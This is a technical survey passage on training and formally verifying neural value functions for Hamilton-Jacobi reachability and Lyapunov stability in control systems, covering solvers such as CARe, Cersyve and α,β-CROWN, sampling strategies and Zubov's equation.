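No trained network satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation exactly, but an engineer can bound the residual over the whole region and all times. Together with a bound on the error at τ = 0, this limits the distance between Vθ and V at every state.

The other option is to take a fixed controller and prove that every state the network labels safe lies outside the failure set, and that the controller's next step from each such state leads to another state labeled safe. By induction, the system never fails if it starts in a state labeled safe. This proof works even if Vθ is a poor approximation of V.

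Most solvers accept only a box, which gives each variable a fixed range. The second fact applies only inside the safe set, which has a complicated shape, so engineers restate it to say that, at every state in the box, the network either labels that state unsafe or labels the next state safe. The proof also has to show that the next state is still in the box, because the solver has checked nothing outside it.

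### Bounding a small network over a box

In front of the pillar with R = 1, and with enough time left, a network with two ReLU units represents the value function exactly:

Vθ(x,y) = (x + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y))/2 − 1.

Suppose we want to prove that Vθ stays below the margin x − 1 in the box 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. The gap between them is (x − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y))/2, and its true minimum over the box is 0.25.

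Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the range of each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least (1.5 − 1 − 1)/2 = −0.25, which does not rule out a negative gap. The bound is loose because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, although one reaches 1 only at y = 1 and the other only at y = −1.

Linear bounds preserve this dependence. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the two units are at most (y + 1)/2 and (1 − y)/2. Their sum is at most 1 because y cancels, so the gap is at least (x − 1)/2, which is at least 0.25. This proves the claim, and in this case the bound is also the exact minimum.

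Sometimes the lines are too loose and the solver has to split the box. Suppose we also want to prove that Vθ is at least (x + y)/2 − 1, the result of always steering left. Vθ minus this bound is (ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) − y)/2. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z). With α = 0 for both units, we can only show that the difference is at least −y/2, which can be as low as −0.5. Splitting the box at y = 0 proves the bound. In the upper half, the first unit equals y and the second is zero, so the difference is zero. In the lower half, the difference is −y, which is never negative. Changing α to 1 for the first unit would have proved the bound without a split.

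### Three kinds of solver

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on α,β-CROWN, a software package that automates this procedure. The package works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation by a line above or below it, until it has a linear bound in the inputs. A linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner, so the minimum of the bound is easy to compute. If the bound is inconclusive, the package cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, a strategy called branch and bound. To bound the slopes of Vθ, it adds the chain-rule calculation to the network and treats the result as a larger network.

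One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before attempting a proof, the program uses gradient steps to search for a counterexample, because finding one makes the proof unnecessary. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Halving every side of a box once produces 64 boxes in six dimensions and 8,192 in thirteen.

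Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU network without approximation. If a unit's input a lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a − ℓ(1 − δ), z ≤ uδ,

where δ is 0 or 1. With δ = 1 these constraints force z = a, and with δ = 0 they force z = 0. The solver then looks for inputs and switch settings that describe a counterexample. A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ settings, although many of them never occur. The dynamics, controller and margin must also be piecewise linear, which excludes sine networks and most physical equations.

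Satisfiability solvers for real arithmetic are the most general of these tools. They search for variable values that make a logical formula true. The solver dReal accepts sines and exponentials, so it can handle both a sine network and nonlinear dynamics. No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly, so dReal allows a small numerical tolerance. This means a counterexample it reports may be spurious, but a report that none exists is exact. These searches are slow because they make little use of graphics processors.

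### CARe: certifying the residual

Solanki and colleagues used dReal in CARe to certify sine networks. They write the equation, in terms of time-to-go, as

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x,∇V)}, with V(x,0) = l(x).

Here the margin appears only at τ = 0. The minimum with zero replaces the condition V ≤ l, because it prevents the value from rising as the horizon gets longer. CARe asks dReal for a state that satisfies

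|Vθ(x,0) − l(x)| > ε₁,

or for a state and a time-to-go that satisfy

|∂Vθ/∂τ − min{0, H(x,∇Vθ)}| > ε₂.

The program splits each absolute value into a positive and a negative case and runs the searches in parallel. If one search finds a counterexample, the others stop, and training resumes with extra points nearby. If all of them come back empty, the comparison argument gives

|Vθ(x,τ) − V(x,τ)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂τ.

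This encloses the BRT from both sides. If ε is the bound at the full horizon, states with Vθ > ε are certainly outside the BRT, states with Vθ ≤ −ε are certainly inside it, and those in between remain undecided. As before, the argument requires the relevant trajectories to stay in the region that the solver has checked.

The case study is a double integrator, a point on a line whose state is its position and velocity and whose control is its acceleration. The task is to find every state the point can reach within one second from a disc of starting states. The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine units, preceded by a layer that supplies powers of the inputs such as x² and τ². Because the certificate depends on the largest residual, the training loss includes the largest residual in each batch as well as the average.

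| Target ε | Training before the check | dReal's running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not meet the last target, so 0.243 is the final bound. The margin function of the starting disc is x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, and shifting its threshold by 0.243 would widen the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86. The bound is therefore loose, even though the checks took 2.7 hours in total. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits network size in practice, and DeepReach's standard network is far larger than this one.

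### Why kinks defeat a tight check

A faster solver would not always give a tighter bound, because no smooth network can have a small residual everywhere along the valley in front of the pillar. Suppose a smooth network matches the margin at τ = 0 and has a residual between −ρ and ρ. Its error is then at most ρ at τ = 1 and 2ρ at τ = 2, so its lowest value across the sideways positions rises by at least 0.5 − 3ρ from (x = 1, τ = 1) to (x = 2, τ = 2). By the earlier argument about this valley, the residual must reach at least 0.5 − 3ρ somewhere between these points. Hence ρ ≥ 0.5 − 3ρ, so ρ ≥ 0.125.

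A solver that has to prove a bound of 0.1 will therefore always find a counterexample, however long training continues. *ConDR* makes the related objection that error-bounding methods enlarge the whole unsafe set by the size of the worst violation, even if that violation occurs in one narrow strip.

Tight checks can succeed on problems with smooth solutions. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, applied α,β-CROWN to a two-variable pendulum that a controller must balance at minimum cost. The problem has no obstacle to pass on one side or the other. A network with 400 hidden units had a residual of at most 0.022% of the running cost, which puts the learned cost within 0.022% of the optimum on suitable subregions. The proof took about two minutes on one graphics processor. With 800 units, the bound improved to 0.014% but the proof took eleven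 minutes. Liu adds that such checks remain difficult in higher dimensions.

ReLU networks can represent kinks, so the solver has to check the kinks as well as the linear pieces between them. The false solution from the wall example, x − min(τ, |y|), is piecewise linear and has zero residual on every piece, so a solver that skipped the kinks would certify it. This is the optimistic error that Jang and Xiao identified. By the definition of a viscosity solution, a function is a subsolution only if every smooth function that touches it from above satisfies the inequality. Smooth functions can touch an upward-pointing crease from above, and at the crease in the wall example, a smooth function with zero sideways slope gives a residual of 1. No smooth function can touch a valley from above, so the valley in the two-unit pillar network needs no check.

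### Cersyve: certifying a given controller

Conditions that compare values instead of slopes avoid this difficulty. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use such conditions in their tool, Cersyve. They work in discrete time, without disturbances, and assume that the controller π is given. In their sign convention low values are safe, so the certified set is the zero-sublevel set of the network. With high values as safe, the two conditions at every state x are

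- if Vθ(x) ≥ 0, then l(x) ≥ 0;
- if Vθ(x) ≥ 0, then Vθ(x⁺) ≥ 0, where x⁺ is the next state under π.

The two-unit pillar network meets both conditions for a robot that always steers outwards. Its value never exceeds the margin. In each step x falls by as much as |y| grows, so the value stays constant. The kink does not affect this result because neither condition uses a slope.

Cersyve trains the network in three stages:

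1. Pre-training fits the value function of the given controller with a discounted recursion on random states.
2. Adversarial training uses gradients to find many counterexamples at once and adjusts the network to remove them.
3. When that search finds almost nothing, an MILP solver checks both conditions. Any counterexample it finds sends the program back to the second stage.

The second stage saves time because the MILP solver is slow and returns only one counterexample per run. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar pipeline but searches the state space more systematically for counterexamples.

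Three techniques make the process fast enough for more than two or three variables. One is a penalty during pre-training that encourages each ReLU unit to stay on or stay off across neighbouring states. This cuts the number of linear pieces in the value network to about a quarter, so the MILP solver has fewer combinations of on and off units to explore. On a three-variable vehicle task, the final proof took 12 seconds with the penalty and 43 minutes without it.

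A second technique improves the search for counterexamples, which lie close to the edge of the set labelled safe. An ordinary gradient search moves straight toward the edge and stops there, often some distance from the nearest counterexample. Cersyve redirects the search to continue along the edge. On the same vehicle task, this reduced the fine-tuning time from 66 minutes to 3 minutes.

The third technique prevents the safe set from shrinking as training removes counterexamples. If a state satisfies the safety constraint and its next state is in a valid safe set, adding that state keeps the set valid. Cersyve therefore raises the network's values at such states. Without this step, the safe set of a six-variable robot arm became empty. With it, the final set contained 40% of the states from which the controller stays safe. Raising values at random states preserved as much of the set but needed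 three times as many training iterations.

Yang and colleagues verified a network for each of nine control tasks, which they released as a benchmark called Cersyve-9. Every value network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and all runs used an eight-core desktop processor. The last column shows the share of truly safe states that the network labels safe. A state counts as truly safe if the controller, starting there, avoids failure for 100 simulated steps.

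| Task | State variables | Fine-tuning | Final proof | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle vehicle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
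| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The robot arm has the most variables, but its dynamics are linear and its final proof took less than six seconds, so the number of variables does not determine proof time. Proofs for nonlinear dynamics are slower because Yang and colleagues must replace the dynamics with a fitted ReLU network to use MILP, and that network adds pieces. Finding the counterexamples is harder than the final proof for the robot arm, whose network failed 14 checks before it passed.

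Seven of the nine proofs apply to systems in which a fitted network replaces the dynamics, the safety constraint or both. Only the proofs for the double integrator and lane keeping apply to the original equations, because only those two systems have both linear dynamics and a linear safety constraint. Yang and colleagues leave the error from the fitted networks to future work. A proof that covered this error would need a bound on the difference between the fitted and true systems.

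Verification is still useful, as a robot dog example shows. An earlier project had used an unverified value network as a safety filter on a real robot dog. In simulation, the dog's controller broke the safety constraint from a starting state that this network labelled safe. The network's value indicated danger only later in the run, which violates the second condition. Cersyve's network labelled every state on that trajectory unsafe.

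The process can fail if training never removes the last counterexamples, the MILP solver runs out of time, or the safe set becomes empty.

### Certifying the neighbourhood of one state

Proving a condition over the whole region is unnecessary if the robot only needs a guarantee for its present surroundings. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) certify one small ball of states at a time for a discrete-time reach-avoid problem with a bounded disturbance.

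They first learn a policy through a discounted value function. The recursion, with positive values meaning success, is

V(x) = max over u and min over d of min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γV(x⁺) } },

where c is the margin to the constraints, r is positive inside the target, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Discounting usually distorts the safe set. Here it multiplies both the reward and the margins along a trajectory by positive factors, so their signs do not change and the exact solution still has the correct zero boundary for every γ. If γ is small enough, the slope of V is also limited, which makes V easier for a network to learn.

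For example, the one-variable system x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, has to get below −1 without falling to −2. From x = 0.5, the best control and the worst disturbance cancel the drift, so the state stays at 0.5. The undiscounted value jumps at this point, but the discounted value is continuous. If the discount factor is very small, however, a late success has a value close to zero, and a small network error can reverse its sign. The experiments used γ = 0.95.

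Their certificate does not rely on the learned value at all. The program simulates the learned policy from a state without disturbance and records the controls. It then bounds how far any other trajectory under the same controls can drift from this one. If the starting states differ by at most εₓ and the disturbance is at most ε_d, the drift after t steps is at most

Lᵗεₓ + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)·L_d·ε_d,

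where L and L_d limit how strongly the next state depends on the present state and on the disturbance. If the recorded trajectory clears every constraint and ends inside the target by more than this drift allows, every start in the ball succeeds.

The same idea works for avoiding the pillar. From (2.5, 0), full sideways motion brings the robot within 0.25 of the pillar at its closest, after 1.25 seconds. If the starting position is off by up to 0.1 and a wind of up to 0.05 blows in any direction, the robot drifts by at most 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.25 ≈ 0.16 in that time, so it still clears the pillar by almost 0.09. This bound relies on nearby trajectories not separating on their own. If they separated by 10% per step, an initial difference would grow fourfold in 15 steps and 17-fold in 30, and the certificate would soon become useless.

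A second version of the certificate replaces the ball around each later state with a tighter set and finds the worst case by second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation. This version is slower but usually less conservative. Both versions ran at about 10 certificates per second in the experiments, fast enough to use in flight.

The method was tested on a race between two drones, with 12 state variables, and a simulated highway scene, with 10. Under random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of sampled states in the learned set for the drones and 99.2% for the highway. In both problems, it succeeded every time from the sets certified by cone programming. In 50 hardware flights from certified states, the controlled drone overtook its rival every time. Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes from this result, which they attributed to weak batteries or motion-capture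 failures. Certificates of this kind don't cover such causes because they lie outside the model.

The computation needed for one certificate grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a region grows much faster. In 12 dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes more than 700 billion balls of radius 0.1.

### What each guarantee covers

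These methods prove different statements, so the number of variables alone is a poor measure of progress. The last row of the table describes the rollout-based certificates of Lin and Bansal.

| Method | Time | Disturbance | Extent of the guarantee | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARe | Continuous | Worst case within bounds | Every state in the region | True optimum, from both sides |
| Cersyve | Discrete | None | Every state in the certified set, forever | Given controller |
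| Li, Lee and colleagues | Discrete | Worst case within bounds | Every state in a small ball | Recorded controls of the learned policy |
| Rollout sampling | Simulated steps | None | All but a fraction ε of the set | Induced policy |

A proof for a given controller, like a rollout certificate, can show that a state is safe but not that no controller could keep the system safe from there, whereas CARe can show both. The discrete-time proofs do not cover what happens between time steps, so a fast robot could hit a thin obstacle without violating either of Cersyve's conditions.

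The largest exact proofs here for whole sets cover two state variables in CARe and six in Cersyve. Cersyve's largest system has four if we count only proofs about the original equations. Li, Lee and colleagues reached 12 variables by certifying small neighbourhoods rather than whole sets. Sampling has certified sets for a quadrotor with 13 variables, and the number of rollouts it needs does not depend on the dimension.

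## Choosing training points: counterexamples and adaptive sampling

When a solver finds a state that violates a condition it is checking, training can use that state as a new data point, as in CARe and Cersyve. Other methods look for informative points without a solver. All of them replace at least part of the uniform sampling that Wang and colleagues describe as typical of DeepReach and its variants.

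### Why uniform points miss the boundary

Only the sign of Vθ decides whether a state counts as safe, so small errors matter only near the boundary of the safe set. In the pillar example with R = 1, about 2.5% of a square six units wide lies within 0.05 of that boundary. About 1,600 of the 65,000 points that DeepReach draws in each iteration would fall in this band.

The same number of points is spread much more thinly in higher dimensions. A grid of 65,000 points has 255 per axis in two dimensions but only three per axis in ten dimensions. Even the 6.5 billion points of a full DeepReach run would give fewer than ten per axis in a ten-dimensional grid.

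The target in the 40-variable publisher-subscriber problem of Lee and colleagues fills less than a trillionth of the state space, so uniform sampling would practically never reach its edge. They sample that edge directly at τ = 0. For longer horizons, they take pairs of states where the network's values have opposite signs and repeatedly halve the line between them to find where the sign changes. This search supplies 42% of the starting states for their rollouts. Another 28% come from earlier rollouts and 30% from uniform sampling, which keeps the values elsewhere from drifting. The search needs no model of the dynamics, but it relies on sign changes in the network's values, so it can't find an unsafe region that the network misses entirely.

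### Sampling where the residual is large

Residual-based adaptive sampling draws many candidate points, computes the residual at each, and picks training points with probability proportional to

|r|ᵏ / (average of |r|ᵏ) + c.

With k = c = 1, a point with ten times the average residual has a weight of 11, while a point with zero residual has a weight of 1. The constant c ensures that no region drops out of training.

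Park and Tu used this method as a baseline and found that it could make the controller worse. Switching from uniform sampling to this method reduced the share of states that the induced policy kept safe from 67% to 40% for a seven-variable race car and from 39% to 23% for a 40-variable publisher-subscriber system. On three other problems, the share changed by about two percentage points or less. One likely reason is that the method keeps choosing points at kinks in V, where a smooth network's residual stays large. It also does not target regions where a wrong function satisfies the equation, because the residual there is small.

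### The counterexample loop

Counterexample-guided training looks for violations of a stated condition:

1. Train the network on the current data.
2. Search for a state that violates the condition.
3. Add that state, and often others near it, to the data and train again.
4. Stop when the search finds nothing.

The guarantee from step 4 depends on the search method. A gradient search starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. It finds many counterexamples at once but explores only the areas around its starting points. If only one in a million starting states leads to a particular failure, 10,000 random starts will miss it 99% of the time. A complete verifier covers the whole region, so if it finds no counterexample, this proves that the region contains none.

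Jang and Xiao search jointly over states, horizons and obstacle layouts for violations and replay the worst ones in training. They don't run a verifier afterwards, so they claim no formal guarantee. In Cersyve, if the gradient search misses a failure, the slow verifier starts too early.

### Mapping the failing region

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* replaces Cersyve's gradient search with a map of the failing states. These are states that the network labels safe although they violate the safety constraint or lead to a state labelled unsafe in the next step. Finding all of them exactly is intractable in general, so the method approximates them:

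1. It samples states across the whole region and checks each for failure.
2. It trains many randomised decision trees to predict failure. Each tree divides the region into boxes.
3. It keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as failing. The aim is to cover a chosen share of the failing volume, such as 95%, with high confidence.
4. It draws states from these boxes, discards any that do not fail, and trains the network on the rest.

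The program redraws the map at regular intervals. If it finds too few failing states in the boxes, it also tries small changes to states that failed before. After enough iterations without a counterexample, a mixed-integer solver checks the network. An inaccurate map can waste time or miss failures, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because the network is certified only if it passes the solver's check.

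The tests covered four Cersyve tasks and RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car that must steer around obstacles. The table shows averages over three runs, with a limit of 150 minutes.

| Task (state variables) | Safe states kept: gradient search | Safe states kept: map | Verifier calls: gradient search | Verifier calls: map | Total time: gradient search | Total time: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
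| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer (4) | none certified | 61.6% | – | 6.3 | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The clearest gains are on the robot arm, where the certified set grew by more than 40%, and on RoboRacer, where gradient search never produced a certificate. The time savings are less certain, because the standard deviation of the baseline's time on the robot arm was larger than its mean, and both methods were tuned for large safe sets and few verifier calls, not for speed.

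A further test replaced the map with uniform sampling and left everything else unchanged. On the two-variable pendulum, training still produced a certificate but took 1,934 iterations instead of 1,563. On the six-variable robot arm, training with the map produced a certificate after 2,129 iterations, while training with uniform sampling had produced none after 5,000.

The map did not enlarge the safe set for the cart-pole system, whose failing region has curved edges. Axis-aligned boxes fit such edges poorly.

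The RoboRacer certificate then served as a safety filter in five simulated runs with random obstacles. The task controller alone crashed in all five runs and the backup controller in four, while the filtered car never crashed. The proof does not fully explain this result, because it covers a simplified model with a corridor of constant width, and the filter also braked whenever the predicted state left the certified set.

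### Following simulated trajectories

Forward trajectory steering, which Park and Tu call Steer2Reach, keeps DeepReach's equation but changes where training enforces it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 512 random states with the full horizon left.
2. Simulate each for 50 steps, using the control and the disturbance that the current network considers best for each side, and add a little random noise.
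3. Pick 4,096 of the visited states at random, each with its time-to-go.
4. Lower the squared residual at these points, treating their positions as fixed.

The next iteration simulates new trajectories with the updated network. The method uses no curriculum, no rollout labels and no sine activations.

Jang and Xiao proved a result that helps explain why these points are useful. Suppose there is no disturbance, Vθ never exceeds the margin, and Vθ is too high by b at some state. Then the positive part of the residual, ∂Vθ/∂τ − H, integrates over time to at least b along the induced policy's path from that state. Under these assumptions, the path from any overestimated state includes points with a positive residual, which steering can reach.

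The false solution in the wall example, x − min(τ, |y|), shows how this works. At (1, 0.5) with two seconds left, it gives 0.5 instead of −1, which is 1.5 too high. Its induced policy steers the robot to the crease at y = 0 in half a second and keeps it there for the remaining 1.5 seconds. A network that rounds the crease has a residual of about 1 there. With steps of 0.04 seconds, the simulated robot jumps back and forth within about 0.04 of the crease. If the network rounds the crease over a strip 0.001 wide, about one in 80 of the simulated points near the crease falls inside the strip, compared with one in 6,000 points sampled uniformly.

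Park and Tu compared steering against uniform sampling and MPC-guided DeepReach, averaging over three runs. All methods used the same number of residual points, but MPC-guided DeepReach also had labels from MPC.

| Problem (state variables) | Kept safe: uniform | Kept safe: MPC-guided | Kept safe: steering | Minutes: uniform | Minutes: MPC-guided | Minutes: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
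| Vertical drone (2) | 50.9% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Pursuit game (3) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Race car (7) | 66.8% | 82.1% | 71.9% | 47 | 306 | 106 |
| Quadrotor (13) | 87.2% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 48 | 118 | 87 |
| Publisher-subscriber (40) | 38.8% | 39.7% | 39.9% | 18 | 83 | 51 |

On the three problems with known solutions, steering also had the smallest error in the values. On the publisher-subscriber system, its relative error was 0.10, compared with 0.57 for MPC-guided DeepReach. In further tests with up to 500 variables, steering's error grew much more slowly than that of uniform sampling. But MPC-guided DeepReach had fewer false safe labels on all three systems where Lee and colleagues compared the two methods, so a smaller average error did not mean fewer of these mistakes.

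Steering did poorly on the race car, which Park and Tu attribute to the simulation. The car's equations divide by its speed and by the speed squared, so small integration errors can grow and carry trajectories out of the training region. Moving stray points back to the region's edge made them pile up there, while deleting them removed mostly the later parts of trajectories. Neither fixed the problem. MPC-guided DeepReach is less sensitive to simulation errors because an inaccurate rollout gives it an inaccurate label but does not affect where it enforces the value function's equation.

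### Tracing the boundary backwards

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) generates points along the edge of the safe set without using the network. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. It attaches a vector p to the trajectory, which serves as the value function's gradient, and requires the control to maximise p·f at every moment.

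A trajectory that barely avoids failure touches the failure set and moves on. If the control cannot jump, the trajectory must touch the set at a tangent, since otherwise it would continue into it. At the moment of contact, this gives

l(x) = 0, p = ∇l(x), p·f(x,u) = 0.

The program starts from random safe states, uses gradient descent to find contact points that satisfy these conditions, and integrates the equations for x and p backwards in time. The states along the way become training points.

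This example uses a round pillar of radius 1, because ∇l does not exist at the corners of the original pillar. On the round pillar's upper front side, the conditions hold at (0.71, 0.71) with full outward steering. There p = (0.71, 0.71) and f = (−1, 1), so p·f = 0. Tracing the motion backwards from this point gives a straight line that meets the centreline at (1.41, 0), the tip of the BRT.

If the program keeps going, it reaches (1.91, −0.5), which is not on the boundary. From there, a robot grazes the pillar if it steers upwards but clears it by 0.71 if it steers downwards. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so some of the points lie well inside the safe set. This wastes some effort but does not train the network on false values, because the points have no labels and only determine where training enforces the equation.

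Dallas and colleagues tested the method on a car, modeled with eight state variables, driving at the limit of its grip around an oval track. In each training set, 40% of the points came from the interior of the safe set and 60% from near its boundary. They generated the points near the boundary using either Pontryagin's conditions or uniform boundary sampling, and trained four networks for each setting.

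| Setting | Failure rate: uniform | Failure rate: Pontryagin |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Three hidden layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Three hidden layers, 70,000 epochs, 4.5-second horizon | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Three hidden layers, 70,000 epochs, 6-second horizon | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The gap narrowed with longer training, so the method mainly saves computation. The learned safe sets also overlapped more with a reference set (0.70 against 0.40 for the small network after 30,000 epochs). But the reference set came from a larger DeepReach network, so the overlap measures agreement with another approximation.

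### What each method needs

| Method | Needs for choosing points | Cost | Follows the network's current errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-based sampling | Residuals at extra points | 1.1 to 1.7 times the training time of uniform sampling | Yes |
| Enumeration | Simulator and fixed controller, plus a verifier for the certificate | 22% to 49% of the time with gradient search | Yes |
| Steering | Accurate simulator and the network's slopes | 1.8 to 2.9 times the training time of uniform sampling | Yes |
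| Pontryagin sampling | Derivatives of the dynamics and the margin | A search for each contact point and a backward simulation | No |

Enumeration needs only the outcome of one time step from each state, so it could use a simulator instead of equations. Its verifier, however, needs a piecewise linear model. Steering and Pontryagin sampling have no verifier, so the networks they train still need a separate check.

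### Repairs that cause new errors

A network's weights affect its output at many states, so correcting the output in one region can make it worse in another. In the original pillar example, training could lower the value at the unsafe state (1.9, 0) by subtracting a constant everywhere, but this would also classify safe states on every side of the pillar as unsafe.

Minimizing the loss can lead to such damage. Suppose a state has a value of 0.02 and leads to a state with a value of −0.01, which violates Cersyve's second condition. If high values mean safe, the loss at this counterexample is the first value minus the second, or 0.03. Training can reduce the loss to 0.01 by lowering the values to −0.05 and −0.06. This removes the violation, but the network now labels both states unsafe, even if both are safe. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a reason safe sets shrink during fine-tuning.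 They also warn that training the network on new corrections may undo earlier ones.

Training on whole failing regions makes the network less likely to fix one state and leave its neighbours wrong. The uniform points of Lee and colleagues and the interior points of Dallas and colleagues ensure that some training happens away from the boundary. Steering draws fresh starting states from the whole region in every iteration, but its trajectories may then cover parts of that region thinly. None of these measures guarantees that a correct label stays correct.

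### Whether the loop ends

A counterexample loop would always end if each repair permanently fixed every state within some fixed distance of the counterexample. Each new counterexample would then lie at least that far from all earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. Training does not guarantee this, because a repair may fix only a smaller neighborhood and later updates may undo it.

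None of these loops has been proven to end with a useful certificate. Kinks can keep CARe searching forever, and Cersyve can run out of time or end with an empty safe set. Enumeration-guided training stops after a fixed number of iterations, with or without a certificate.

Steering also runs for a fixed number of iterations, but its training points move whenever the network changes. A lower loss in one iteration therefore does not ensure a lower loss in the next. Park and Tu tried to account for this by differentiating through the choice of points, but training became unstable. Pontryagin sampling avoids the problem because its points do not depend on the network.

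## Neural Lyapunov functions from Zubov's equation

Many controllers must also return a system to an equilibrium, a state in which it can remain at rest. After a fault in a power grid, for example, the generators either regain synchrony or lose it. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. Like the safe set, it is a level set of the solution to a first-order equation, and researchers use much the same tools to train and verify neural networks on both equations.

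### Lyapunov functions

Suppose the controller is fixed, so that x' = f(x), and the equilibrium is at x = 0. A Lyapunov function E(x) is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory:

∇E(x)·f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

The Lyapunov function E behaves much like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. If the inequality holds throughout a bounded set where E ≤ c, a trajectory that starts in this set stays there, and E decreases along the trajectory as it approaches the equilibrium. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction.

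The system x' = −x + x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. It converges to 0 only from starting points between −1 and 1, so the region of attraction of 0 is the interval (−1, 1). The function E = x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. An engineer who checks the inequality only for |x| ≤ 0.5 certifies only half of the region. Training on [−2, 2] would fail, because no function can satisfy the inequality at the equilibrium x = 1. To train on the inequality, an engineer therefore has to choose a training region inside the unknown region of attraction.

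### Zubov's equation

Zubov's method replaces the inequality with an equation. It starts from a running cost ω(x) that is positive away from the equilibrium, such as |x|², and adds it up along the whole future trajectory:

A(x) = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ω(x(t)) dt.

With a suitable cost, this total is finite if the system returns from x and infinite if it does not. A network cannot represent infinity, so the method compresses the total into W = 1 − exp(−αA), where α is a positive constant, and sets W = 1 where A is infinite. Since A falls at the rate ω along a trajectory, the chain rule gives

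∇W(x)·f(x) = −α·ω(x)·(1 − W(x)), with W(0) = 0.

The region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1.

In the example, take ω = x² and α = 2. Then A(x) = −½ ln(1 − x²) for |x| < 1, and W = x². This satisfies the equation because

W'(x)·f(x) = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −2x²(1 − W).

The condition W < 1 gives (−1, 1), the whole region of attraction.

Zubov's equation has no time-to-go, because W depends on the entire future, and no maximum over controls, because the controller is fixed. Its solution also differs from the reachability value function at the boundary, where V passes through zero and keeps falling, whereas W reaches 1 and stays there. A network that returns 0.99 instead of 1 outside the region would therefore place every outside state in the set W < 1. In practice, engineers certify a lower level, such as W ≤ 0.9, which still covers |x| ≤ 0.95 in the example.

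### Uniqueness and kinks

Like the reachability equation, Zubov's equation has wrong solutions. In the example, 1 − C(1 − x²) satisfies it for every constant C, and C = 0 gives a function that equals 1 everywhere. The condition W(0) = 0 selects C = 1. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) proved that, on a bounded region, W is the only continuous viscosity solution with W(0) = 0 and the correct boundary values. They also proved that approximate solutions converge to W if their slopes stay bounded and their largest residuals and boundary errors go to zero. Like Hofgard's theorem for DeepReach, this one concerns the largest residual, whereas training lowers the average.

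Kinks cause less trouble here than in reachability problems. With smooth dynamics, a smooth cost and an exponentially stable equilibrium, W is smooth everywhere except possibly on the boundary of the region of attraction. In the example, W has a kink at x = ±1, where x² meets the constant 1. But trajectories never cross this boundary, so the slope across it hardly affects ∇W·f, and a smooth network can round the kink with only a small residual. The shape of W at the boundary also depends on α. With α = 4, W = 1 − (1 − x²)² joins the constant smoothly, while with α = 1 the slope of W becomes infinite there.

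### Training

Liu and colleagues train a network to minimize the sum of three averages: the squared residual of Zubov's equation at random points, the squared error where W is known in advance, and the squared distance to labels from simulation. Because the controller is fixed, the program can compute each label by simulating one trajectory and adding up its cost, without searching over controls. Earlier work had fitted networks to such labels alone, and adding the equation's residual enlarged the regions that a solver could verify.

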